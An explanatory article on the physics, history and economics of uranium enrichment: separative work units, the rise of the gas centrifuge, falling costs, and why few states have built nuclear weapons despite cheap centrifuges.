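# Falling uranium enrichment costs and the limited spread of nuclear weapons

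## What does enriching uranium involve?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, above its natural level of 0.7%. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium as fuel, and a state that enriches uranium much further can build a nuclear weapon from it. The first enrichment plants were huge and used so much electricity that only a few governments could afford them. Since the 1960s, the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning tube that separates the isotopes in a gas, has made enrichment far cheaper, and countries as poor as Pakistan and North Korea have learned to do it. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The reasons so few states have them matter to nuclear policy and to efforts to limit other dangerous technologies that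 are getting cheaper, such as artificial intelligence.

Enrichment matters because producing fissile material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

### Two isotopes, two uses

Isotopes are variants of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Every uranium atom has 92 protons. About 99.3% of natural uranium is uranium-238, with 146 neutrons, and nearly all the rest is uranium-235, with 143.

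Those three neutrons make a large difference to how the nucleus behaves. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a uranium-235 nucleus splits readily when a slow or fast neutron strikes it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself. Uranium-238 almost never splits when a slow neutron strikes it. A fast neutron may split it, but uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons without splitting to sustain a chain reaction alone.

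Most power reactors use ordinary water to slow neutrons down, because slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Water also absorbs some neutrons, and natural uranium has too little uranium-235 to make up for the loss, so these reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5% uranium-235. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, the Canadian Candu reactor can run on natural uranium because it uses heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons, while some advanced designs require fuel enriched to close to 20%.

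Nothing slows the neutrons in a weapon, so the chain reaction has to run on fast neutrons, some of which may be lost to uranium-238. The lower the enrichment, the more uranium the weapon needs. *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, explains that ordinary reactor fuel is no direct weapons threat because the mass required would be far beyond practical use. Designers therefore want about 90% uranium-235 or more, the level known as weapons-grade.

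By convention, uranium below 20% is low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at 20% or more is highly enriched (HEU). The physical boundary is less sharp than the legal one. Holdren describes 20% as the level at which an explosive becomes theoretically possible, though hardly practical because of the mass required. The updated version of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) says that uranium somewhat below 20% is probably usable in a weapon too, in larger quantities. The dispute concerns fuels for advanced reactors, and nobody in it claims that 4% fuel could be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

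Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. When uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays over hours and days into plutonium-239. Like uranium-235, plutonium-239 can sustain a chain reaction. A chemical process called reprocessing then separates the plutonium from the used fuel. The United States developed reprocessing during the Second World War and used some of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). The Hiroshima bomb used uranium.

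The Union of Concerned Scientists rates plutonium separation as easier than uranium enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, which well-established chemical methods can separate. Holdren calls reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment. Both judgements can hold, because the chemistry of reprocessing is simpler but the work around it is harder. Used fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remote handling, and the state must have a reactor before it can start. Enriching uranium requires none of these, and Wood and colleagues consider the centrifuge particularly well suited to a first weapon.

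### Sorting atoms by weight

The two isotopes have the same number of electrons, so their chemistry is almost identical and the methods that work for plutonium are of little help. But their masses differ by 1.27%, and plants exploit this difference using uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that is a gas at fairly low temperatures. Natural fluorine has only one isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium. The lighter molecule weighs 349 atomic units and the heavier 352, a difference of less than 1%.

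The *separation factor* measures how well one machine separates uranium-235 from uranium-238. It is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream that leaves the machine, divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. A factor of 1 means the machine has separated nothing.

Gaseous diffusion, the first large-scale method, pushes the gas through porous barriers. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they pass through slightly more often. A gas molecule's average speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its mass, so the separation factor cannot exceed the square root of 352/349, or about 1.004, however good the engineering.

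In a centrifuge, the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall of the spinning tube, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A gentle circulation along the tube multiplies this effect from one end to the other. One advantage of the centrifuge is that separation depends on the difference in mass between the two kinds of molecule, which is three units however heavy the molecules are. Separation also increases with the speed of rotation, so better machines can separate more. Wood and colleagues give typical separation factors of 1.2 to 1.5.

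Raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of 1.2 per stage instead of 1.004 greatly reduces the number of stages needed. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for about every 140 of uranium-238, and at 90% enrichment the ratio is nine to one. Enrichment to weapons-grade therefore has to raise the ratio about 1,260 times. This takes nearly 1,800 stages if each multiplies the ratio by 1.004, but a few dozen at most if each multiplies it by 1.2 to 1.5. Real plants need more stages than this simple calculation gives, but the contrast is about the right size, and much of the later history follows from it.

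Both methods need a *cascade* of many separating units, in which each stage further enriches the product of the last. Connecting units in series raises the level of enrichment, and connecting them in parallel raises the quantity produced. A centrifuge plant needs many machines in parallel because each one holds only a few grams of gas. The depleted gas from each stage goes back to an earlier one so that more of its uranium-235 can be recovered.

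### Measuring the work

It is hard to measure how much enrichment a plant has done. Kilograms of product are a poor measure because a kilogram at 90% takes far more effort than a kilogram at 4%. The rise in percentage is also a poor measure because it depends on what is inside the machine, and a fair measure of the machine should not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* gives the example of a centrifuge full of one pure isotope, which spins exactly as it would with a mixture but enriches nothing.

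The British physicist Paul Dirac solved this in 1941. He assigned to each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on its composition, and counted the work of a plant as the value it adds. A plant has three streams: the feed, the enriched product, and the depleted waste or *tails*. Let F, P and W be their masses, and f, p and w the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Nothing disappears on the way, so two balances hold, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235:

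F = P + W

F·f = P·p + W·w

The separative work S is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

where the value function is V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)].

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches purity in either. Sorting makes the tails purer in uranium-238, so they have value in this sense, although nobody may want them. V has no units, so S is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one *separative work unit* (SWU).

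Despite its name, the SWU is not a unit of energy, and two plants can deliver the same number of SWU with very different electricity bills. The centrifuge became so important because it lowered the cost per SWU. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that in an ideal cascade, S is proportional to the total flow of material, and so to the equipment and energy required. This makes the measure useful to economists. For any one technology, the cost is the number of SWU times the price per SWU.

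Making 1 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 4% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%, takes about 5.3 SWU. The two balances give 9.0 kg of feed and 8.0 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 2.92 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplied by the masses, these come to 2.9, 46.2 and 43.8. The separative work is the total for the product and tails minus the total for the feed, or 2.9 + 46.2 − 43.8.

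By the same calculation, producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% takes 218 kg of feed and about 193 SWU, and leaves 217 kg of tails. Holdren gets 202 SWU because he rounds the feed's U-235 content to 0.7% and enriches to 93%.

The operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. Leaving less reduces the natural uranium needed but takes more SWU, so an SWU figure is incomplete without the tails level. In the World Nuclear Association's example, producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 5% takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of natural uranium with tails at 0.25%, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kg with tails at 0.20%.

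The number of SWU needed for a bomb depends on how much uranium the bomb contains, which varies with the design. Inspectors instead use a fixed amount called a *significant quantity*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in peaceful use, defines this as the approximate amount of material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* sets the amount at 8 kg for plutonium and, for HEU, at 25 kg of contained uranium-235. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses. Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) quotes an account that traces the uranium figure to the agency's first glossary, published in 1980, and describes it as roughly the amount of material for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb.

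One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing that much takes about 5,400 SWU, at 193 SWU per kilogram of enriched uranium, and about 6 tonnes of natural uranium.

### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

Enriching uranium to 4% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, even though the percentages are far apart. To make 1 kg at 90%, a plant needs 24.2 kg of 4% fuel. Producing that fuel takes 5.28 SWU per kilogram, or 128 SWU in all. Enriching it to 90% takes another 65 SWU. The total is again 193 SWU, of which 128 is 66%.

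The table extends the calculation to other levels, all with natural feed and 0.3% tails.

| Uranium-235 in the product | SWU to make 1 kg from natural uranium | Kilograms needed to make 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.3 | 24.2 | 66% |
| 5% | 7.2 | 19.1 | 71% |
| 20% | 38.3 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 60% | 125.4 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 90% | 192.9 | 1 | 100% |

Enriching uranium takes the most work in the early stages, when the plant has the most material to handle. Making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium begins with 218 kg of natural uranium, almost all of it uranium-238. By the time the material reaches 4% uranium-235, the plant has discarded 194 kg, leaving a ninth of the original mass, and each further step works on less. At 20%, less than 5 kg is left, which is one reason governments pay such attention to that level and were alarmed when Iran went on to 60%.

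A different choice of tails hardly changes the result. With tails of 0.2%, the total work for a significant quantity rises to about 6,300 SWU, and 68% of it is done by the time the uranium reaches 4% enrichment.

One link between civilian fuel and weapons is the stock of fuel. About 670 kg of uranium at 4% could serve as the feed for one significant quantity, while a large reactor, by Holdren's figures, takes around 20 tonnes of slightly richer fuel every year. Fuel already made into solid pellets would have to be turned back into gas before anyone could enrich it further, but a plant that makes LEU already has it as gas.

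The other link is the plant itself, because the same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons. Producing a year's fuel for one large reactor takes about 140,000 SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association. At 5,400 SWU each, that is enough for 26 significant quantities a year. Holdren's comparable calculation gives 15 to 30 weapons, and Wood and colleagues speak of dozens. A country that can fuel a single power station therefore has far more enrichment capacity than a first bomb requires, and a lawful reason to own it. A plant with one twenty-sixth of that capacity would be too small to be of much use to an electricity company, but it could still produce a significant quantity in a year.

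## How much cheaper has enrichment become?

Nobody would have built a plant that small with gaseous diffusion. The centrifuge made it practical, but how much cheaper it made enrichment depends on which cost one measures. Each SWU now takes about a fiftieth of the electricity it once did, but American utilities pay almost the same number of dollars for one as they did in 2006. The most important cost for weapons is the minimum a state must spend on a plant that can make material for one bomb a year. That has fallen from something like the cost of a wartime industrial mobilisation to perhaps $20 million.

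### How the centrifuge came back

Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated chlorine isotopes in a centrifuge in 1934, before anyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible. His machine was an early favourite for enriching uranium in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and in 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). But the project's managers had concentrated all the centrifuge work in Beams's laboratory, and they gave up on centrifuges in 1944 because he could not get his machines to run well enough.

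Wellerstein was reviewing a history by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy specialist now at MIT, who blames the failure on Beams's design rather than the technology of the day. Kemp argues that a working centrifuge was possible during the war because most of the engineering that later made it work dated from around 1900. Wellerstein calls this a bold conclusion. It is a judgement about what might have happened, and Beams had only a few years to find a working design. Still, if Kemp is right about the engineering, the centrifuge did not depend on any expensive invention, which helps explain why poorer countries could later build it.

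After the war the United States had working diffusion plants and saw little reason to look for another method. Work on centrifuges continued in the Soviet Union, where captured scientists including Max Steenbeck and the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe solved the problems Beams had encountered in the early 1950s. Their changes, which Wellerstein describes as clever but hardly revolutionary, let the rotor spin with very little friction or vibration.

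The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956, and he began promoting the centrifuge in the West. In 1958 and 1959 he worked at the University of Virginia, Beams's university, where he showed the Americans how to build the Soviet machine. The progress reports appear to have been unclassified. In 1960 the US government recognised that the centrifuge could spread nuclear weapons and began to classify the research, but non-Americans had made the main advances outside the United States. Wellerstein points out that researchers in the United States then needed a security clearance to work on centrifuges, while Europeans could carry on more freely.

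According to Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, the US government also worried that a cheaper European method threatened its control of the Western enrichment market. The government therefore started a new centrifuge programme. For 25 years the programme had the best-performing machines in the world, but it never produced a commercial plant. In 1985 the government chose lasers as the successor to diffusion, and later abandoned that project too.

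The Soviet Union had built centrifuge plants, and American intelligence was slow to accept it. In a 2025 lecture at MIT, Kemp said that 34 years passed between the first Soviet plant and the official American conclusion that the Soviets had centrifuges. Zippe had shown the Americans what a Soviet machine could do, but many analysts still assumed that the Soviets enriched uranium by diffusion, as the United States did.

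Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1971 to enrich uranium commercially with centrifuges. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes it as the only commercial centrifuge programme of the time that was intended solely to make LEU and was not controlled by an established nuclear power such as the United States or the Soviet Union. Pakistan's weapons programme later drew partly on technology stolen from Urenco. The British and Dutch governments each still own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest.

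Diffusion took another four decades to disappear. Russia stopped using it in 1992, France closed its Georges Besse plant in 2012, and the last large American plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, shut in 2013 after 60 years. In its final years diffusion made up about a quarter of the world's enrichment capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association. Old plants can outlast the arrival of cheaper technology because their owners have already paid for them, and will keep them going until the running costs alone exceed the full cost of buying SWU elsewhere or building a replacement.

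### Electricity

Electricity was most of the running cost of diffusion, and 70% of the production cost at Paducah, according to the plant's operator. Each stage has to compress the gas and remove the resulting heat, and making reactor fuel takes about 1,400 stages. The World Nuclear Association puts diffusion's consumption at 2,400 to 2,500 kWh per SWU. A centrifuge uses little power once it is up to speed because it spins in a vacuum, and modern centrifuge plants need 40 to 50 kWh per SWU.

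The table applies 2,400 and 50 kWh to three quantities of enrichment.

| Task | Separative work | Electricity with diffusion | Electricity with centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One significant quantity of HEU | 5,400 SWU | 13 million kWh | 0.27 million kWh |
| A year's fuel for one large reactor | 140,000 SWU | 336 million kWh | 7 million kWh |
| A year's output of France's present plant | 7.5 million SWU | 18,000 million kWh | 375 million kWh |

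Commercial enrichment now uses far less electricity. At 2,400 kWh per SWU, Georges Besse needed nearly 3,000 megawatts of continuous power to produce its full capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year. The four reactors beside it had a combined output of 3,660 megawatts, and most of their electricity went into enrichment. In the United States, by one estimate, enrichment took 7% of all electricity at the height of the Cold War. The centrifuge plant that replaced Georges Besse has about 70% of its capacity and, at 50 kWh per SWU, would draw a little over 40 megawatts.

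For a single bomb, however, the saving in electricity costs is small. Thirteen million kWh is a steady 1.5 megawatts for a year, and at an illustrative price of 5 cents per kWh, it would cost about $650,000. Centrifuges cut that to around $13,500. Wartime diffusion plants and small ones would have needed more than 2,400 kWh per SWU, and a state's first centrifuges would probably need more than 50. But even several times $650,000 would not have stopped a government that wanted nuclear weapons.

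The size of the plant did stop most of them. However little weapons-grade uranium a state wants, it first has to build the whole chain of well over a thousand diffusion stages, each with its own compressor and cooling equipment. The owner of a centrifuge plant can start small and add machines later. Argentina did run a small diffusion plant on and off until 2018, but it never produced fuel commercially.

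### Why cheap machines did not make SWU cheap

Companies that sell enrichment chose centrifuges over diffusion because centrifuges use far less electricity. At 5 cents per kWh, diffusion uses $120 of electricity for each SWU, which is more than American utilities paid for the finished service in 2025. Centrifuges use $2.50 worth, about one-fiftieth as much. The total cost of a SWU has fallen by a much smaller factor, because a centrifuge plant is expensive to build and its owner has to recover that money.

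Centrifuges have shifted much of the cost of enrichment from electricity to construction. Urenco has invested about $5 billion in its plant at Eunice, New Mexico, which can deliver 4.3 million SWU a year, according to POWER's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* (2026). The French company Orano plans to spend $5 billion on a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a capacity of 7.4 million SWU a year. Eunice therefore cost about $1,160 for each SWU of annual capacity, and Oak Ridge would cost about $680. Centrifuges last about 25 years. If the owner has to earn 7% a year on the investment over that time, construction adds roughly $100 to the cost of each SWU at Eunice and $58 at Oak Ridge. These figures are rough because Urenco's investment was spread over two decades and Orano's is only planned.

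Prices have moved for other reasons. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects them from utilities every year. Its *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) gives an average price for each year from 2006, so it includes only the last years of gaseous diffusion and misses the decades in which Urenco grew. The average mixes deliveries under old and new contracts, so it responds to the market much more slowly than the spot price, which a buyer pays for prompt delivery.

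| Year | Average paid by US utilities, per SWU (EIA) | Spot price per SWU (World Nuclear Association) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $106.57 | |
| 2010 | $136.14 | $160 |
| 2013 | $142.22 | |
| 2016 | $131.00 | $60 (March) |
| 2020 | $99.51 | |
| 2022 | $101.03 | $92 (March) |
| 2024 | $97.66 | |
| 2025 | $108.70 | |

These prices are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2006 and 2025, so the average fell by more than a third in real terms. That fall is consistent with centrifuges replacing gaseous diffusion, but much of it came from a glut.

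The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear power station led to the shutdown of many reactors, and demand for fuel dropped. Enrichment companies kept producing anyway, because centrifuges run continuously for decades, are costly to stop and restart, and use little electricity. Some of the surplus went onto the market, and the spot price fell from $160 in 2010 to $60 in March 2016. Utilities still paid an average of $131 that year, since many were tied to contracts from before the slump.

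UxC, a company that tracks nuclear fuel prices, says in its *Enrichment Market Outlook* that many utilities' decision to leave Russian suppliers after the invasion of Ukraine is likely to change the market more than any other event. Russia had 27.1 million SWU of annual capacity in 2022, or 44% of the world total. Its centrifuges are also cheap to build. In his 2025 lecture, Kemp said the Russians were adding capacity they could not use, perhaps to drive their competitors out of business, until sanctions got in the way.

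Western buyers are therefore competing for the other half of the world's capacity, some of which is in China. Spot prices reached record highs by the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the investment site Zacks. They were still rising when Urenco published its results for that year, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels*. Urenco had orders worth €21.3 billion, some of them for the 2040s. The average price that American utilities paid rose by 11% in 2025, far less than record spot prices would suggest, again probably because of the age of their contracts.

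The break with Russia is not complete. A 2024 law bans Russian enriched uranium from the United States, but the government can grant waivers until the end of 2027. Russia's share of the enrichment bought by American utilities rose from 20% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Nuclear Stocks Decouple Further From Positive Headlines As Goldman Makes The Case* (2026) reproduces remarks from November 2026 in which the head of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said the United States would find it extremely difficult to expand its electricity supply much without Russian cooperation. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but new Western plants will take years to build. Urenco will start building its next plant at Eunice in 2029 and finish installing the machines in 2036. American regulators have moved their target for reviewing Orano's licence from April to June 2027. The Senate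 voted in November to let companies start building enrichment plants before they have a licence, but the House of Representatives had not yet agreed.

One company's plans suggest that the machines themselves have not become more expensive. Before 2009, Orano's predecessor, Areva, planned to build a plant in Idaho for $2 billion with a capacity of 3.3 million SWU a year, or about $610 per SWU of annual capacity. Orano's current plan comes to $680, which is less than the earlier $610 after adjusting for inflation. Neither plant exists, and companies often underestimate such costs, but the plans show no increase that could explain record prices. Buyers are paying more because they no longer want to use the cheapest supplier.

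The market price of enrichment matters little to a state that wants a bomb, because no commercial supplier will enrich uranium for a weapon. At the 2025 average price, the 5,400 SWU needed for one significant quantity would cost about $590,000, but the state cannot buy them and has to build its own plant.

### The least a state must spend

The largest enrichment plant of the Second World War was the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. It had 44 acres under one roof, employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and in 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, compares it with a plant that uses 1960s centrifuges and could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. He writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a plant, and that it would fit into a school cafeteria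 (quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). He estimated that in 2014 it might cost as little as $20 million.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Oak Ridge was built to arm a great power. Kemp says in the lecture that it could make enough uranium for about 20 weapons a year. Dividing by 20 gives 600 workers, a little over two acres and about a seventh of Detroit's electricity for each weapon per year. The centrifuge plant still needs far less of each. Dividing this way also makes gaseous diffusion look better than it was, because a plant with a twentieth of Oak Ridge's output would have cost more than a twentieth as much.

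Kemp's figure of $20 million seems plausible because it leaves room for machines worse than Urenco's and for the lack of any saving from mass production. Spread over 5,400 SWU a year, it is about $3,700 per SWU of annual capacity, three to five times the cost of the commercial plants at Eunice and Oak Ridge. The plant could not compete commercially. Even if it ran without trouble for ten years, construction alone would cost about $370 per SWU, more than three times what American utilities pay for enrichment. That would not matter to a government that wants a weapon, which is why neither a high nor a low market price has much effect on whether states take up enrichment.

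The estimate also suggests that the entry cost of enriching uranium for weapons fell mainly in one step. Kemp dates the change to the 1960s, when the basic centrifuge became available. Companies have since made their machines larger, faster and more durable, but these improvements matter much less to a weapons program that needs a few thousand SWU than to a company selling millions.

A nuclear weapons programme would cost more than the $20 million for a working enrichment plant. A state starting from nothing would also have to pay for failed prototypes and the years its engineers spend learning. The estimate is for a country that already has those engineers and the workshops they need. The natural uranium for each significant quantity would cost around $0.9 million at the price American utilities paid in 2025, if the state could find a seller, and another facility would have to turn that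 uranium into gas. The state would then have to design and build the weapon, and it would need an aircraft or missile to carry it. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, once estimated that becoming a nuclear power would cost $100 million, five times Kemp's figure, even for a buyer who could find what he needed on the market.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of other countries' responses when they discover the plant, which for some states has been far higher than the cost of the centrifuges. But for construction costs alone, the conclusion would hold even if Kemp's estimate were ten times too low. The plant would then cost $200 million, a twenty-fifth of what Urenco has spent at Eunice.

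## How many states could build nuclear weapons, and how many did?

Almost every government could afford the $20 million that a minimal centrifuge plant might cost. If the price of an enrichment plant had been the main obstacle, dozens of states would probably have nuclear weapons by now. American officials feared in the early 1960s that this would soon happen. About fourteen countries have since developed, without foreign help, centrifuges that could make weapons-grade uranium. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and only Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich the uranium for its first.

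### The forecasts of the early 1960s

In 1960 the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), estimated how long various countries would need to make HEU for a weapon in a small, secret centrifuge plant. The National Security Archive (2012) later released the study. Union Carbide grouped countries by their level of industry and technical education, and concluded that even a country with little industry could make the HEU in about 8 years with help from an industrial country. It revised its estimates in 1964.

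| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American advances | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | not possible | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

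Union Carbide built centrifuges between the two studies. A team of no more than 15 people took 15 months to master the machine and run a cascade. The estimates cover the whole time until a hidden plant has made enough uranium-235 for a weapon, and the company may have learned from experience how much work remained after that first cascade. It knew little in 1960, when it reported no sign that anyone had run even two centrifuges connected together, although the Soviet Union had opened its first full plant in 1957.

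Knowledge of American advances cut Union Carbide's 1964 estimate for an industrial country from 8 years to 5, so the company thought secrecy could delay such a country by roughly three years. But the US government had already released Zippe's reports describing the Soviet machine, and AEC officials knew that many countries had engineers who could use such information. One official, Algie Wells, told the State Department that 20 to 30 countries besides the leaders had the necessary skills.

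AEC chairman John McCone pointed out that an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop the centrifuge if it chose. McCone suspected that controlling the technology might be almost impossible but thought it worth trying (Burr, 2015). British experts warned that enough research was already public for a country to build inefficient centrifuges that could still make HEU.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. Earlier that year, the US Defense Department had predicted eight new nuclear states, for a total of twelve, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). Both forecasts were too high. In the more than sixty years since, only six more states have built nuclear weapons: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Only China and Israel did so within Kennedy's ten years, and South Africa later dismantled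 its weapons.

Union Carbide estimated what a country could do if it tried, while the Defense Department predicted what governments would choose to do. Defense officials expected cost, the lack of a military need, legal limits, foreign reactions and moral pressure to deter some governments. Kennedy's figure of 25 is close to the AEC's count of countries with the right skills, and it is a better estimate of how many states could build the bomb than of how many would.

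### Twenty countries with centrifuges

Kemp's 2014 article is the fullest test of those early judgements about ability. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, as he explains in MIT News' *3 Questions*. He also wrote up the results in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), where he argues that most specialists get a false picture of how the technology spreads because they look at the latest states to cause alarm. Western intelligence agencies were watching the smugglers, so they were more likely to discover a programme that bought from them than one that relied on its own engineers.

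Kemp counts twenty countries that have acquired centrifuges. Seventeen began with small, simple machines that export restrictions do little to control, and fourteen developed these far enough to make weapons material without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on Kemp's article, also gives fourteen. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives thirteen when summarising the same article in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but the difference is unimportant.

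The teams that developed centrifuges were small. The American and British programmes that began in 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each, and their engineers started with essentially no centrifuge experience. Both had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia took almost six years, longer than any other country that worked alone, but it never had more than six people on the project. The average across all programmes with known dates was 25 months, give or take 11. Making the machines in quantity takes more people but less skill, and the British hired milkmen to produce parts for their first pilot plant.

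These times are much shorter than Union Carbide's, mainly because Kemp stops counting when a centrifuge is ready for mass production. The state still has to build a plant, get it running and enrich enough uranium. Brazil's programme began in 1979 with ten to twenty people, and in 1987 the country's president announced that it had enriched uranium. Those eight years were about as long as Union Carbide had expected an intermediate country to need for a weapon, and Brazil had not announced that it had anywhere near enough HEU for a bomb. The programme later grew to 100 to 150 people. By 2005 it had cost about $250 million, far more than Kemp's $20 million for a minimal plant, although that total covers a quarter of a century of development.

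Zippe's reports seem to have mattered more than any smuggler in the early years. After the US government released them, new programmes started in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and almost all of these countries based their research on the reports. The official aim was usually peaceful, but Kemp believes that many of these governments, perhaps most, also understood that centrifuges would give them *nuclear latency*, the ability to make weapons material while having no weapons.

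Kemp later traced the technology through nine countries, including Australia and Japan, that became capable of making weapons, though there is no evidence that they set out to build any at the time. He again found that public information and basic technology were enough. He also found that earlier work on the older type of centrifuge that Beams had developed saved a country about a third of a month on average, with an uncertainty of nearly a year in either direction, so it made no measurable difference. Kemp warns against using his averages to predict how long a new programme would take, because he has no staff or budget figures for most countries and a slow programme may have been a low priority.

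Kemp concludes from this history that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge without foreign help, which goes further than his evidence. The twenty countries all acquired centrifuges, so we cannot tell from them how often such attempts fail. Many of them were also rich. Australia, Sweden, Italy and Japan had advanced industries, and China and India, though poor, had large scientific establishments. Peru would be a better test of "nearly all states", because Union Carbide put it in the lowest class in 1964, but it has never tried to build centrifuges. Pakistan, which the company put in the same class, did build them, but with designs that A. Q. Khan stole in the 1970s while working as a metallurgist for a Dutch contractor.

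Specialists disagree about how much Pakistan needed Khan. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the illicit trade, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and depended on foreign purchases. Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran already had programmes before outsiders helped them, and would almost certainly have succeeded alone. He thinks Khan probably slowed Pakistan down by bringing home an advanced machine that was much harder to build than the Soviet one.

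Nobody can know how far Pakistan would have got without Khan. But Kemp names eight states that sought centrifuges for military purposes (Pakistan, Brazil, Iraq, Libya, Iran, South Africa, Syria and North Korea), and all of them received foreign help or at least an offer of it. The clearest successes without help came from countries that did not use their centrifuges to make a first bomb. These successes are good evidence that an industrial country with enough time can develop the technology, but weaker evidence about poor or isolated governments that want a weapon soon, which worry other states most.

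### What the first weapons were made of

Counting South Africa, ten states have built nuclear weapons.

| State | First acknowledged test | Material in the first weapon |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Plutonium |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Plutonium |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Plutonium |
| France | 1960 | Plutonium |
| China | 1964 | HEU from gaseous diffusion |
| Israel | None | Probably plutonium |
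| India | 1974 | Plutonium |
| South Africa | None | HEU from an aerodynamic process |
| Pakistan | 1998 | HEU from centrifuges |
| North Korea | 2006 | Plutonium |

Israel is the least certain entry because it has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. By most accounts, it used plutonium from its reactor at Dimona, but Sokolski writes that it also illicitly acquired American weapons-grade uranium. Neither material would have come from Israeli centrifuges. South Africa also looked into centrifuges but enriched the uranium for its weapons by sending fast-moving gas through stationary equipment.

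China had a centrifuge programme from 1961, but the uranium for its first bomb came from a diffusion plant at Lanzhou. Around 1960, the AEC's director of classification had argued that China would not obtain diffusion technology for many years. China was already building the plant, and completed it in 1963. American officials, who overestimated how many states would build nuclear weapons, in this case underestimated how soon a poor country could use the most expensive enrichment method.

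Pakistan is therefore the only state whose first nuclear weapon depended on centrifuges. Centrifuges have been more useful to states that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union used them on a large scale to enrich uranium for its arsenal, and North Korea turned to them after starting with plutonium.

Timing explains part of this. Five of the ten states had tested a weapon by 1964, when few countries had working centrifuges. A basic reactor was much simpler to build than a diffusion plant, and a government could buy a large research reactor abroad and call it peaceful. The other five states built weapons later, and four of them still used a method other than centrifuges. AEC staff had judged in 1960, however, that centrifuges were slightly more attractive than reactors to a state that wanted a bomb. Reactors had a proven record, but they needed more uranium, more workers and more specialised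 equipment, and were harder to hide.

### States that stopped short

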